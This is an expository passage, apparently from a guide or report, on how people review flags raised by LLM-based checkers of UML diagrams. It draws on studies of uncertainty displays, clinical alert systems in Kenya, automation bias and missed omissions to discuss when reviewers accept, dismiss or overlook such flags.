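Showing people the LLM's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

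None of the uncertainty displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the LLM more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without a display). Those who saw it for each step searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. People may have treated the numbers as a substitute for checking. If so, a reviewer would read a flag's percentage and skip its sentence.

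A team can use its own records instead of the LLM's estimate. The garage checker uses seven wordings of its question about contradiction, so the team could group past flags by the number of "yes" votes and count how many in each group were right. For example, if 36 of 40 flags with seven "yes" votes were right, and 24 of 40 with fewer, precision would be 90% (95% interval 76% to 97%) in the first group and 60% (43% to 75%) in the second. The intervals almost touch despite the 30-point difference because each group has only 40 flags.

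Such a percentage is valid only for diagrams with a similar error rate. If the team measured the 90% on drafts in which 20% of elements were wrong, seven-vote flags would be right 65% of the time on diagrams in which 5% of elements are wrong, and 27% of the time on diagrams in which 1% are. Using another LLM or a different kind of specification can also change the figures.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability without validating it for the specific task and context. A correction from another field is no substitute for that validation. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of LLM judges hadn't tested whether a correction fitted to one task carries over to another. A team should leave the percentage out unless it has its own records, in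 which case it could show the count, such as "36 of the last 40", so that the reviewer also sees how little data there is.

### How strongly to interrupt

A tool can draw attention to a flag in several ways, from mild to forceful:

- It marks the element and shows the details when the modeller selects it.
- It adds the flag to a list that the modeller goes through at the end.
- It opens a message that the modeller has to close.
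- It refuses to generate code or submit the diagram until someone has decided on the flag.

Shimangaud and colleagues propose the mildest form for use during modelling. MUSE is similar. It puts a badge on the suspicious step, gives a short explanation when the user points at it, and shows the evidence and repairs after a click. Its users described the warnings as "obvious" and "localized", so a mild signal can be noticeable enough, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare MUSE's signal with a more forceful one.

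The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of interrupting the modeller. In the earlier example, verifying a flag took three minutes and a false alarm wasted five more. If each pop-up also breaks the modeller's concentration for five minutes, whether or not the flag is right, the break-even precision rises from 23% to 37% when a caught error saves 30 minutes, and from 53% to 87% when it saves only ten.

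Pop-ups therefore suit flags that are very likely to be right or that concern serious errors. Blocking makes sense only just before an error would cause serious problems, for example when someone is about to generate code from a diagram with a flagged multiplicity. The modeller should still be able to keep the element and continue, because the flag may be false.

If the evidence is hidden behind a mild signal, a busy modeller may not open it. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting information, so their results apply to people who looked at it. The contradicting sentence is short enough to appear whenever the repair button does, while the LLM's reason can stay hidden until the reviewer clicks to see it.

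### Novices and experts

Shimangaud and colleagues designed their checker mainly for novice modellers. They expect marking elements as correct to give novices confidence and let them concentrate on the rest of the diagram. Novices also need more explanation, since someone who isn't sure what an asterisk means can't judge a flag about it. The sentence "A service can take place in any number of garages" helps them, and the error type could link to a short definition.

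Palod and colleagues' experiment suggests that the best explanation depends on how much a person knows. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the LLM's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for those who also saw arguments for and against it. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, those who saw the arguments did better, at 64% compared with 47%. These subgroups were small, so the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that an expert needs little more than the element and the sentence, and that other text can hinder their judgment.

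Experts don't necessarily check more carefully than novices. Chen and colleagues classified three of their 15 participants as "delegators" who largely trusted the agent's output, and two of the three were experts. The six experts finished their tasks in about 18 minutes on average and the nine novices in 22, but this difference could be due to chance.

MUSE lets users choose among five levels of detail, from the title of a step down to the code. They often changed the level, which suggests that one person may want different amounts of detail at different times. An expert in UML may also be new to the subject of the specification, so a single setting for "novice" or "expert" would often be wrong. A tool could therefore show everyone the same element, sentence and choice of actions, and keep the definitions, reasoning and counterargument one click away.

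## How reviewers accept or dismiss a flag

After reading the flagged element, the sentence that contradicts it and the LLM's reason, the reviewer has to work out whether the mistake is in the diagram, the specification or the flag itself.

### Deciding on one flag

Five steps cover most cases:

1. Restate the claim in one sentence that gives both what the diagram allows and what the specification requires.
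2. Read the quoted sentence in the specification, together with the sentences around it.
3. Check that the sentence concerns this element and not a similar one.
4. Look for a reading on which the diagram and the sentence are both right.
5. Change the diagram, change the specification, or dismiss the flag and write down the reason.

This procedure is untested, but it targets mistakes that Shimangaud and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues found in their own checkers' flags.

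With the seeded error in the garage diagram, the steps take less than a minute. The claim is that the diagram lets a service take place in several garages, while the specification allows only one. Sentence 6 is about services and the garages they happen in, so it concerns the "place" end. Nothing in the text mentions a car that moves to a second garage halfway through a repair, as the modeller might imagine, so the modeller changes the asterisk to 1.

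An inventive reviewer can explain away almost any contradiction, so in the fourth step a reading should count only if the text supports it or the client confirms it. A modeller who knows that cars do sometimes move between garages should still ask the client.

When the flagged error is a missing item, the third step has no element to check, so the reviewer should search the diagram for the item, which may appear under another name. MCeT once flagged a missing step for when the pilot is not in control, but the step was in the diagram.

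### The two false flags in Galaxy Sleuth

Both of the garage checker's false flags were on the diagram for a game called Galaxy Sleuth. A class project at the University of Nevada, Reno describes a game of that name as an online whodunnit closely modelled on the board game Clue. The diagram that Shimangaud and colleagues tested has 14 associations, while the average is about four, so the checker had more to mix up.

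For one flag, the checker mistakenly compared an association with a sentence about a different association between the same two classes. In the garage example, suppose the specification also says that each garage owns one courtesy car. The diagram then has two associations between Garage and Car: "owns", with a 1 at the Car end, and "services", with an asterisk at that end. The same mistake would be to match "services" with the sentence about the courtesy car and flag the asterisk.

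The claim looks odd once restated, because it implies that a garage can service only one car. In the third step, the reviewer finds that the checker relied on a sentence about owning a car, not servicing one, and can dismiss the flag. The asterisk could still be wrong, so the reviewer has to find the sentence about servicing and check the asterisk against it.

The other false flag is harder to dismiss because it passes the first three steps. According to the specification, a player who announces an incorrect hypothesis "cannot pose hypotheses any longer", so the LLM rejected a multiplicity that allows any number of hypotheses. The LLM cited the right sentence, and that sentence does concern players and their hypotheses.

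The fourth step resolves the conflict. The multiplicity limits how many hypotheses can belong to a player, while the sentence limits when the player can add another. If the diagram keeps a record of past hypotheses, a player who has posed four and then drops out still has four, so a multiplicity of 0 would be wrong even then. It also helps to imagine making the change. With a multiplicity of 0, no player could ever pose a hypothesis, and the game would be unplayable.

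The modeller still has to record the rule about incorrect announcements, either as a written constraint on the class diagram or in a diagram of the game's behaviour. A good reason for dismissing the flag would therefore be "This rule limits when something can happen, not how many there can be; add it to the behaviour diagram".

Reviewers can expect more flags like this. Shimangaud and colleagues found seven attributes that the checker left unclassified because the LLM had reasoned about changes over time. In another of their examples, the LLM cast doubt on a diagram in which a garage provides services, because the garage does so only on weekdays. They suggest adding an instruction to the prompt to ignore time. If reviewers record why they dismiss flags, a builder can see which changes to the prompt are worth trying.

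Some specifications are too unclear for a reviewer to settle a flag by reading them. In *Requirement Document*, Cheung, Dodd and colleagues (2001) list their student team's questions about Galaxy Sleuth. They weren't sure whether a hypothesis could name only the planet the player was on, or which planet counted if the player wanted to travel on through a wormhole. Their text may differ from the one in the checker's test, but their questions show that people can find the rules for hypotheses confusing too.

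### When to change the specification

MCeT's false flag about the autopilot shows that the specification needs to change. The flag arose because two sentences describe how the pilot engages the autopilot, but only one mentions the "engage switch".

The natural reading is that selecting the autopilot means selecting the switch, so the diagram is right to have a single message for both. But the sentences could also describe two ways of engaging the autopilot, in which case the diagram is missing a message. Whoever is responsible for the requirements, not the reviewer, should decide which is meant, and could then replace both sentences with one: "The autopilot shall engage when, and only when, the pilot selects the engage switch."

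A tool that offers only "accept" and "dismiss" would not record this result. The reviewer would dismiss the flag, and the next engineer would find the same two sentences.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

Shimangaud and colleagues have yet to run their study with modellers, so the best evidence on how people respond to flags at work comes from medicine. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the record or leave it as it is.

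In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a patient's blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the missing diagnosis and recommended looking for the cause, for example with iron tests. The clinician could check the flag against the blood test, much as a modeller can check one against the specification. The final record includes iron deficiency anaemia but no new tests, so the clinician accepted the finding without following all the advice.

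*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, and the others used the same record system without it. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| | Number of red alerts |
|---|---|
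| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| **What the clinician did** | |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Didn't follow it | 232 |
| **The panel's view of that decision** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

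Of the 1,000 cases, the panel approved of the advice in 918, clinicians didn't follow it fully in 805, and the panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 716. These groups are so large that at least 439 cases must belong to all three, which implies a good deal of under-reliance.

Some of these clinicians may have had reasons that the panel couldn't see, because it judged each case only from the record. For example, a patient might have refused a test, or the pharmacy might have run out of a drug.

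Despite the good advice, patients did about equally well with and without the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

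### Good advice is not the same as a correct flag

The panel rated whether the advice was safe and appropriate, so the 92% does not measure the precision of the red alerts. Advice can be safe and appropriate even when nothing is wrong. "Measure the blood pressure again" is usually harmless, and so is "check this multiplicity" in a modelling tool. A checker that gave such advice about every element would get excellent ratings despite having very low precision.

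An earlier study of AI Consult, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring precision. In it, 108 physicians who weren't told about the tool looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how often they found a significant error for each colour of the tool's last response.

| Part of the visit | Errors when the last response was red | Errors when it was green |
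|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 33.6% |

Errors were more likely when the response was red, except for tests. But these figures only approximate the precision of the alerts. A visit counts as having an error even if the physician found a different problem from the one in the alert, which makes the alerts look more accurate. On the other hand, the table leaves out alerts that the clinician resolved, and those may have been right more often.

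The physicians also often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa was only 0.22. By a rough calculation, they agreed on 61% of visits, compared with the 50% expected by chance. MCeT's two judges had a kappa of 0.79. A modelling team is therefore better able to find out whether its reviewers decide correctly, provided the specification is clear.

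### Why the 2025 study found fewer errors

Korom and colleagues' results look more encouraging than the trial's. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
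| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |
| Main result | Fewer errors | No significant difference |
| Funding | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

The trial and the 2025 study seem to conflict mostly because they used different measures. In the trial, too, clinicians with the tool kept better records, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The 2025 study didn't find a clear benefit for patients either. In a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

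In the trial, clinicians could copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into their notes, which may have made the notes look better to reviewers without improving care as much. Something similar could happen in modelling, since a diagram that satisfies the checker doesn't necessarily lead to better software.

Clinicians also got more encouragement to act in some studies than in others. During the first month of the 2025 study, Penda trained clinicians but did little else to promote the tool. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult, which could have been chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians, and over the next seven weeks treatment errors were 13% lower with AI Consult. The coaching may have helped, but the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable.

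### Why people leave a correct flag alone

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. It also ran the tool invisibly for clinicians in the comparison group, so it knew which alerts they would have received. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had hardly changed what they did.

Korom and colleagues point out that an alert may be left unresolved because the clinician didn't see it, didn't read it, or read it and decided against it. Only the last is a decision about the flag. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. In one case, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts didn't appear reliably at that stage and Penda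 wasn't yet recording who had acknowledged them.

Other alerts came too late because some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicine, and others had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the checks earlier, running them whenever a clinician finished an important field, and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. A modeller who has just presented a diagram to a client may be equally reluctant to reopen it.

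False alerts can also teach people to ignore correct ones. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Penda adjusted its prompts during the first month to remove other unhelpful alerts, such as those asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer.

After these changes and the coaching, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. During the coaching, each clinician saw how their rate compared with their colleagues'. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians left no red alerts unresolved.

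The fall in unresolved red alerts may not be entirely good, because some red alerts are false, and a clinician who always clears them may sometimes be changing a correct decision just to turn the alert green. Clinicians can also clear an alert harmlessly, by adding a missing detail to the record. Physicians found fewer errors, which suggests that many of the changes were real improvements, but the fall in unresolved alerts is not enough by itself to establish this.

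### Why an acceptance rate tells you so little

The share of flags that reviewers accept depends on three things:

acceptance rate = precision × share of correct flags accepted + (1 − precision) × share of false flags accepted

One known number can't determine three unknown ones. In the invented table below, each reviewer gets 100 flags and accepts 70 of them.

| | Correct flags | Correct flags accepted | False flags accepted | Right decisions |
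|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 70 | 63 | 7 | 86 |
| Reviewer who accepts 70% at random | 70 | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Reviewer with a worse checker | 50 | 45 | 25 | 70 |

The first two reviewers have the same checker and the same acceptance rate, but the first makes 14 wrong decisions and the second makes 42. The third reviewer's checker is right only half the time, but the acceptance rate doesn't show this.

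The same problem affects OpenAI's finding that programmers change their code after about half of its reviewer's comments, and the higher number of warnings people resolved with MUSE. Approval ratings don't solve it. Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the AI Consult responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight, and many visits still ended with an unresolved red alert.

A falling acceptance rate can be a good sign. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among those who could not. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some common mistakes. If modellers learn in the same way, the checker's precision will fall because there will be fewer errors to find, and a careful reviewer will accept a smaller share of the flags. A manager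 who set an acceptance target would then push reviewers to make wrong changes.

To learn how well reviewers decide, a team needs someone else to judge a sample of both accepted and dismissed flags without knowing the reviewers' decisions.

### Who decides in safety-critical work

In everyday modelling, the person who drew the diagram can usually decide alone whether to accept or dismiss a flag, but a second person should be involved when a mistake could hurt someone. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such an arrangement at CLEARSY, a French company that checks data for the European Train Control System. This data includes speed limits and the positions of balises, devices on the track that send information to passing trains.

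Here the LLM reads the official specifications and drafts rules in a mathematical language. The solver, an ordinary program, then applies these rules to the track data and flags every case that breaks one. People review the rules as well as the flags, because the flags are only as reliable as the rules and an LLM wrote the rules.

| What people review | Who reviews it | Grounds for rejecting it |
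|---|---|---|
| Link between a specification clause and its rules | Signalling engineer and specialist in the mathematical language | The rules miss the clause, misread it or go beyond it |
| Draft rule | Specialist in the mathematical language | The rule is too strict or too loose, or uses the wrong units |
| Test scenario written by the LLM | Signalling engineer | The train simulator refuses to load it or behaves oddly |
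| Case that breaks a rule | Specialist in the mathematical language and signalling engineer | The rule is wrong, the location is unclear or nobody can tell what to fix |

The last row is the closest to a decision on a flag. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart. Lecomte and Germain report that the LLM sometimes confused positions along one piece of track with positions on the whole network. In an invented example, two pieces of track start at the same point and run in opposite directions. One balise is three metres along the first piece and the other is four metres along the second, so they are seven metres apart. A rule written with this confusion could subtract one position from the other, get one metre and wrongly report an error. The engineers should correct the rule and leave the balises where they are.

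Before CLEARSY began using LLMs, it already required an engineer other than the designer to review rules and data. It now requires the same review for whatever the LLM writes. This arrangement is sensible, but its benefit has not been measured: Lecomte and Germain had not yet reported how many drafts the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took. In a first test on data in which the team had planted errors, seven of 42 rules reported a problem, and each problem was a planted error.

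A modelling team could adopt the second-engineer rule, but it has to decide which flags that person should review. At Tencent, a second person reviewed only the warnings that the first had judged false. This catches correct flags that the first person dismissed, but not false flags that they accepted. For a safety-critical diagram, the second engineer should check both dismissed and accepted flags, because acting on a false flag introduces an error that the checker will probably not flag next time.

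Lecomte and Germain also plan a log that pairs everything the LLM proposes with the solver's verdict. For a model checker, the log should include the human decision. This is what an entry might look like for the flag about hypotheses in Galaxy Sleuth:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Element | Number of hypotheses per player, multiplicity *, diagram version 12 |
| Claim | The number should be 0 after an incorrect announcement. |
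| Evidence | The sentence that bars the player from posing more hypotheses, specification version 3 |
| Checker | Versions of the LLM and the prompts |
| Opened | Yes, by the modeller |
| Decision | Dismissed, diagram unchanged |
| Reason | The sentence limits when a player can pose hypotheses, not how many. |
| Follow-up | Add the rule to the behaviour diagram. |
| Confirmed by | Second engineer |

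The "opened" entry shows whether a reviewer dismissed a flag or nobody read it, which Penda couldn't tell in the case of the infant. The version numbers are needed because a dismissal is valid only for the versions of the element and sentence that the reviewer compared. The tool can keep the flag hidden while both stay the same. If someone rewrites the rule about incorrect announcements, the tool should show the flag again, with the earlier reason for dismissing it.

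## Over-reliance on flags and on their absence

Reviewers can rely too much on a checker's flags and also on the absence of flags. If the checker doesn't flag a wrong multiplicity at the "place" end of the garage diagram, the modeller may never look at it.

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people using automation make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. The paper also distinguishes misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which false alarms often cause. The AI Consult trial showed a good deal of disuse, so a remedy for over-reliance shouldn't just make reviewers suspicious of every flag.

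### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid. In a discussion of flying and medicine, *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have. On this account, the alert takes the place of people's own search, even if they don't believe the aid is infallible. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that such lapses come from the way attention works, not from mere carelessness, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies this finding to safety engineering.

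*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error in an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Compared with no software, correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. Some of the increase came from participants acting on false alerts. Participants also missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they had no software. Most of the missed errors were serious, and some could have been lethal.

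Participants made somewhat more errors of omission than of commission, but the difference was clear only when they were interrupted during a simple task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so the prescribing figures are not a basis for predicting how often a modeller will make the same mistakes.

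### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether reviewers notice a bad checker after a few false flags and stop following it.

In the largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice from an LLM on five of them. On the first four, the LLM was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confidence on average). This resembles a false flag on a correct element. Some students had a conversation with the LLM, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question.

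The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | LLM had been right four times | LLM had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad assistant. Those who didn't see them followed it about as often as the good one (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment on questions that students were unsure about, a consistently wrong LLM persuaded 89% of the students who got no feedback, and a consistently right one persuaded 90%. The students rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, yet relied on it just as much. Asking reviewers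 whether they trust a checker is therefore a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

People also started with high trust in the LLM. In the fourth experiment, the LLM persuaded people 83% of the time on the first question where they disagreed with it, while a human adviser persuaded them 50% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the danger for modellers. Jones and colleagues instructed the LLM to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, and participants had no text to check its claims against, whereas a modeller can read the specification. But modellers often lack the feedback that protected the students, because they don't find out whether a flag they accepted was right until the software fails, and may not find out even then.

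The results are also a reason to be cautious about letting the LLM defend its flags in a chat window. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints, even when the LLM was wrong, but they also helped people tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions without feedback, conversations persuaded people 81% of the time when the LLM argued for a right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong one, while hints were about equally persuasive in both cases.

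### Where the missed errors were

The test of the garage checker shows where a reviewer should look for errors without flags. Shimangaud and colleagues report the following totals for the diagrams with seeded errors:

| Verdict | Wrong elements | Correct elements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (flagged) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 24 | 67 | 91 |
| Aligned | 0 | 234 | 234 |
| Total | 74 | 301 | 375 |

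All 24 missed errors were among the 91 unclassified elements. A reviewer who reads only the flags can find at most 50 of the 74 errors. One who also reads the unclassified elements can find all 74, but has to look at 141 elements, or 38% of the total. The printed totals leave out one diagram. Including it gives 25 errors among 98 unclassified elements and still none among the aligned ones.

An unclassified element was wrong 26% of the time, compared with 20% for an element picked at random, so the lack of a classification isn't evidence that an element is correct. A tool that displays only flags makes unclassified elements look the same as confirmed ones.

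Whether the unclassified elements are worth reading depends on the base rate of errors. The next table assumes that the checker leaves the same shares of wrong and correct elements unclassified as in the test, and that each unclassified element takes three minutes to check.

| Share of all elements that are wrong | Unclassified per 1,000 elements | Errors among them | Reading time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
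| 20% | 243 | 65 | 11 minutes |
| 5% | 228 | 16 | 42 minutes |
| 1% | 224 | 3 | 3½ hours |

Reading the unclassified elements of a rough draft is clearly worthwhile if catching an error saves half an hour. If colleagues have already reviewed the diagram, reading them is worthwhile only where an error would be expensive or dangerous.

The 234 correct "aligned" verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. With no errors among 234 elements, the long-run error rate could still be about 1.3%, or three errors in a set of that size. Only the 74 wrong elements tested whether the checker approves errors. It approved none of them, but its long-run rate of approving errors could still be as high as 4%.

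The answer key also counted it as a success when the checker marked an original diagram as aligned, even if that diagram contained a mistake. The test covered only three kinds of seeded error.

### What the checker cannot flag

Some errors outside those three kinds would probably get an "aligned" verdict. Suppose the modeller gives the attribute "date" the type Boolean, which can hold only true or false. The checker's template leaves out the type, so it still produces "A service has a date." Sentence 3 of the specification supports that statement, so the checker would label the attribute "aligned" even though it can't store a date.

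A missing element is different because there is nothing to mark. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that asking an LLM directly whether anything is missing works badly. They studied notes that AI software writes from medical consultations. They took accurate notes, removed one fact from some and added or altered a statement in others, then had LLMs compare each note with the transcript.

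Across eight simple ways of asking, the LLM rated notes with an added or altered statement below the accurate version 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. It rated notes with a missing fact below the complete version 50–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the LLM was given a single note, as in real use, none of the eight methods could reliably separate notes with a missing fact from complete ones.

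Taking a vote over eight answers, improving the prompt's wording and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to solve the problem. Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an altered statement gives the LLM words to compare with the transcript, while a missing one gives it none.

It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. A version of this method with a separate step for each task flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which put the whole procedure in one prompt and gave the LLM more room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions failed when the deleted fact was also stated elsewhere in the note.

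MCeT's requirement check works in the same order, so these results support its design. For the garage, the LLM would first extract "every garage has an address" from sentence 6 and then look for an address in the class Garage. But Fox and colleagues' better method still missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes, so a report that nothing is missing is weak evidence that a diagram is complete.

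Newer LLMs may do better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues ran their eight simple methods without a reasoning budget, and when they switched to a Gemini LLM, one method caught about a fifth of the incomplete notes with few false alarms. People also miss many omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the missing facts in patient messages, though they caught other errors at about the same rate.

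### Does AI assistance narrow a hazard analysis?

Missing items matter most in safety engineering, where no specification lists every way a system could hurt someone. Siddique argues that an LLM's hazard analysis can make engineers overlook hazards they would have found alone. In his example, an LLM analyses a care robot for elderly people and lists mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list may not think about how a person with dementia will react to the robot's warnings.

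Siddique calls this the competence shadow and divides it into four effects. In his calculation, he represents each effect as the remaining share of the engineer's ability to find further hazards.

| Effect | What happens | Assumed share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The LLM's list shapes what the engineer thinks of as a hazard. | 80% |
| Attention | Checking the list takes time away from looking for other hazards. | 30% |
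| Confidence | The engineer drops some hazards because the LLM didn't list them. | 70% |
| Time pressure | Managers shorten the schedule because the LLM was fast. | 60% |

Multiplying the four shares leaves about 10% of the engineer's ability. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the LLM finds 65%. Together, they find:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer and the LLM together would therefore find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working. The share found is 84% if the engineer does the analysis and the LLM only formats it, 88% if three engineers and the LLM work separately and then combine their lists, and 90% if one engineer works first and the LLM then looks for gaps.

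Siddique says that these percentages are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions in his formulas. In his example, starting from the LLM's list does no harm if the engineer keeps at least 67% of the ability to find other hazards. If framing, attention and confidence each reduce that ability by only 10%, and the schedule stays the same, the engineer and the LLM together find 87% of the hazards, slightly more than the engineer alone.

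The comparison is also uneven because the 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. With a single engineer, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly less than the engineer would find without the LLM. The time cut also applies only when the LLM goes first. If managers also cut the time of an engineer who works first, the 90% falls to 67%.

The paper's rule for when an LLM is good enough to go first contains a mistake. The stated threshold is 74% of hazards, but the formula gives 84%.

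The direction of the effect is still plausible. In the prescribing experiment, people missed more errors when the software gave no alert. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Neither study involved hazard analysis, so they support his concern about anchoring on an LLM's output but not his numbers.

With a model checker, the risk of over-reliance depends on who is reviewing. A modeller who drew the diagram without help has already done their own analysis, but a second engineer who opens it with the flags already showing is closer to Siddique's worst case.

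### Flags plus a search of the rest

A simulation of benefit payments shows what a team can gain by searching beyond the flags. SNAP is the US programme that helps people on low incomes to buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if errors affect 6% or more of the money they pay out. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used past payment records to compare three ways of checking cases before the money goes out:

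- **AI flags:** An LLM flags possible errors in the case file, and staff check only those.
- **Risk scores:** A statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the riskiest ones without flags.
- **Both:** Staff check all the flags first and then search the cases without flags, starting with the riskiest.

Of the 27 states and districts that began at or above 6%, AI flags brought 19 below that threshold, risk scores brought 25 below it, and the combination brought 26 below it. Where risk scores and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

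AI flags failed in some states because many errors can't be detected from the file. For example, if an applicant never mentions a job, the LLM has nothing to compare. Checking only the flags soon brought the error rate below 6% in California, but staff in Massachusetts ran out of detectable errors while the rate was still above 6%.

The combined method also missed errors, because staff didn't search a case for other errors once they had checked its flags. This was one reason the District of Columbia stayed above the threshold. It had to remove 57% of its errors, measured in dollars, and the combined method removed 55%. In a class diagram, the equivalent mistake would be to correct a flagged multiplicity and overlook a wrong one at the other end of the same association.

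Chohlas-Wood did not use a real LLM in the simulation, but assumed that one would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. With AI flags alone, the number of successes ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which errors counted as visible.

The simulation also leaves out over-reliance. It assumes that when staff search an unflagged part of a case, they find and correct the errors there half the time, even after the LLM has screened the case. Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates but not lower ones. If staff searched less carefully because the LLM had found nothing, the combined method would lose some of its advantage.

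A modelling team could follow the same order, reviewing the flags first and then the unclassified elements in the parts of the diagram where errors would do the most harm. To find missing elements, someone also has to check each statement in the specification against the diagram.

### Remedies and their costs

A general warning isn't enough. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, but many still gave up correct answers.

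A stronger remedy is to have reviewers examine the diagram before they see any flags. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But Jones and colleagues' participants had also answered every question before they got advice, so answering first doesn't always prevent over-reliance. It may work better when reviewers have a specification, because they can check it when a flag contradicts their judgment.

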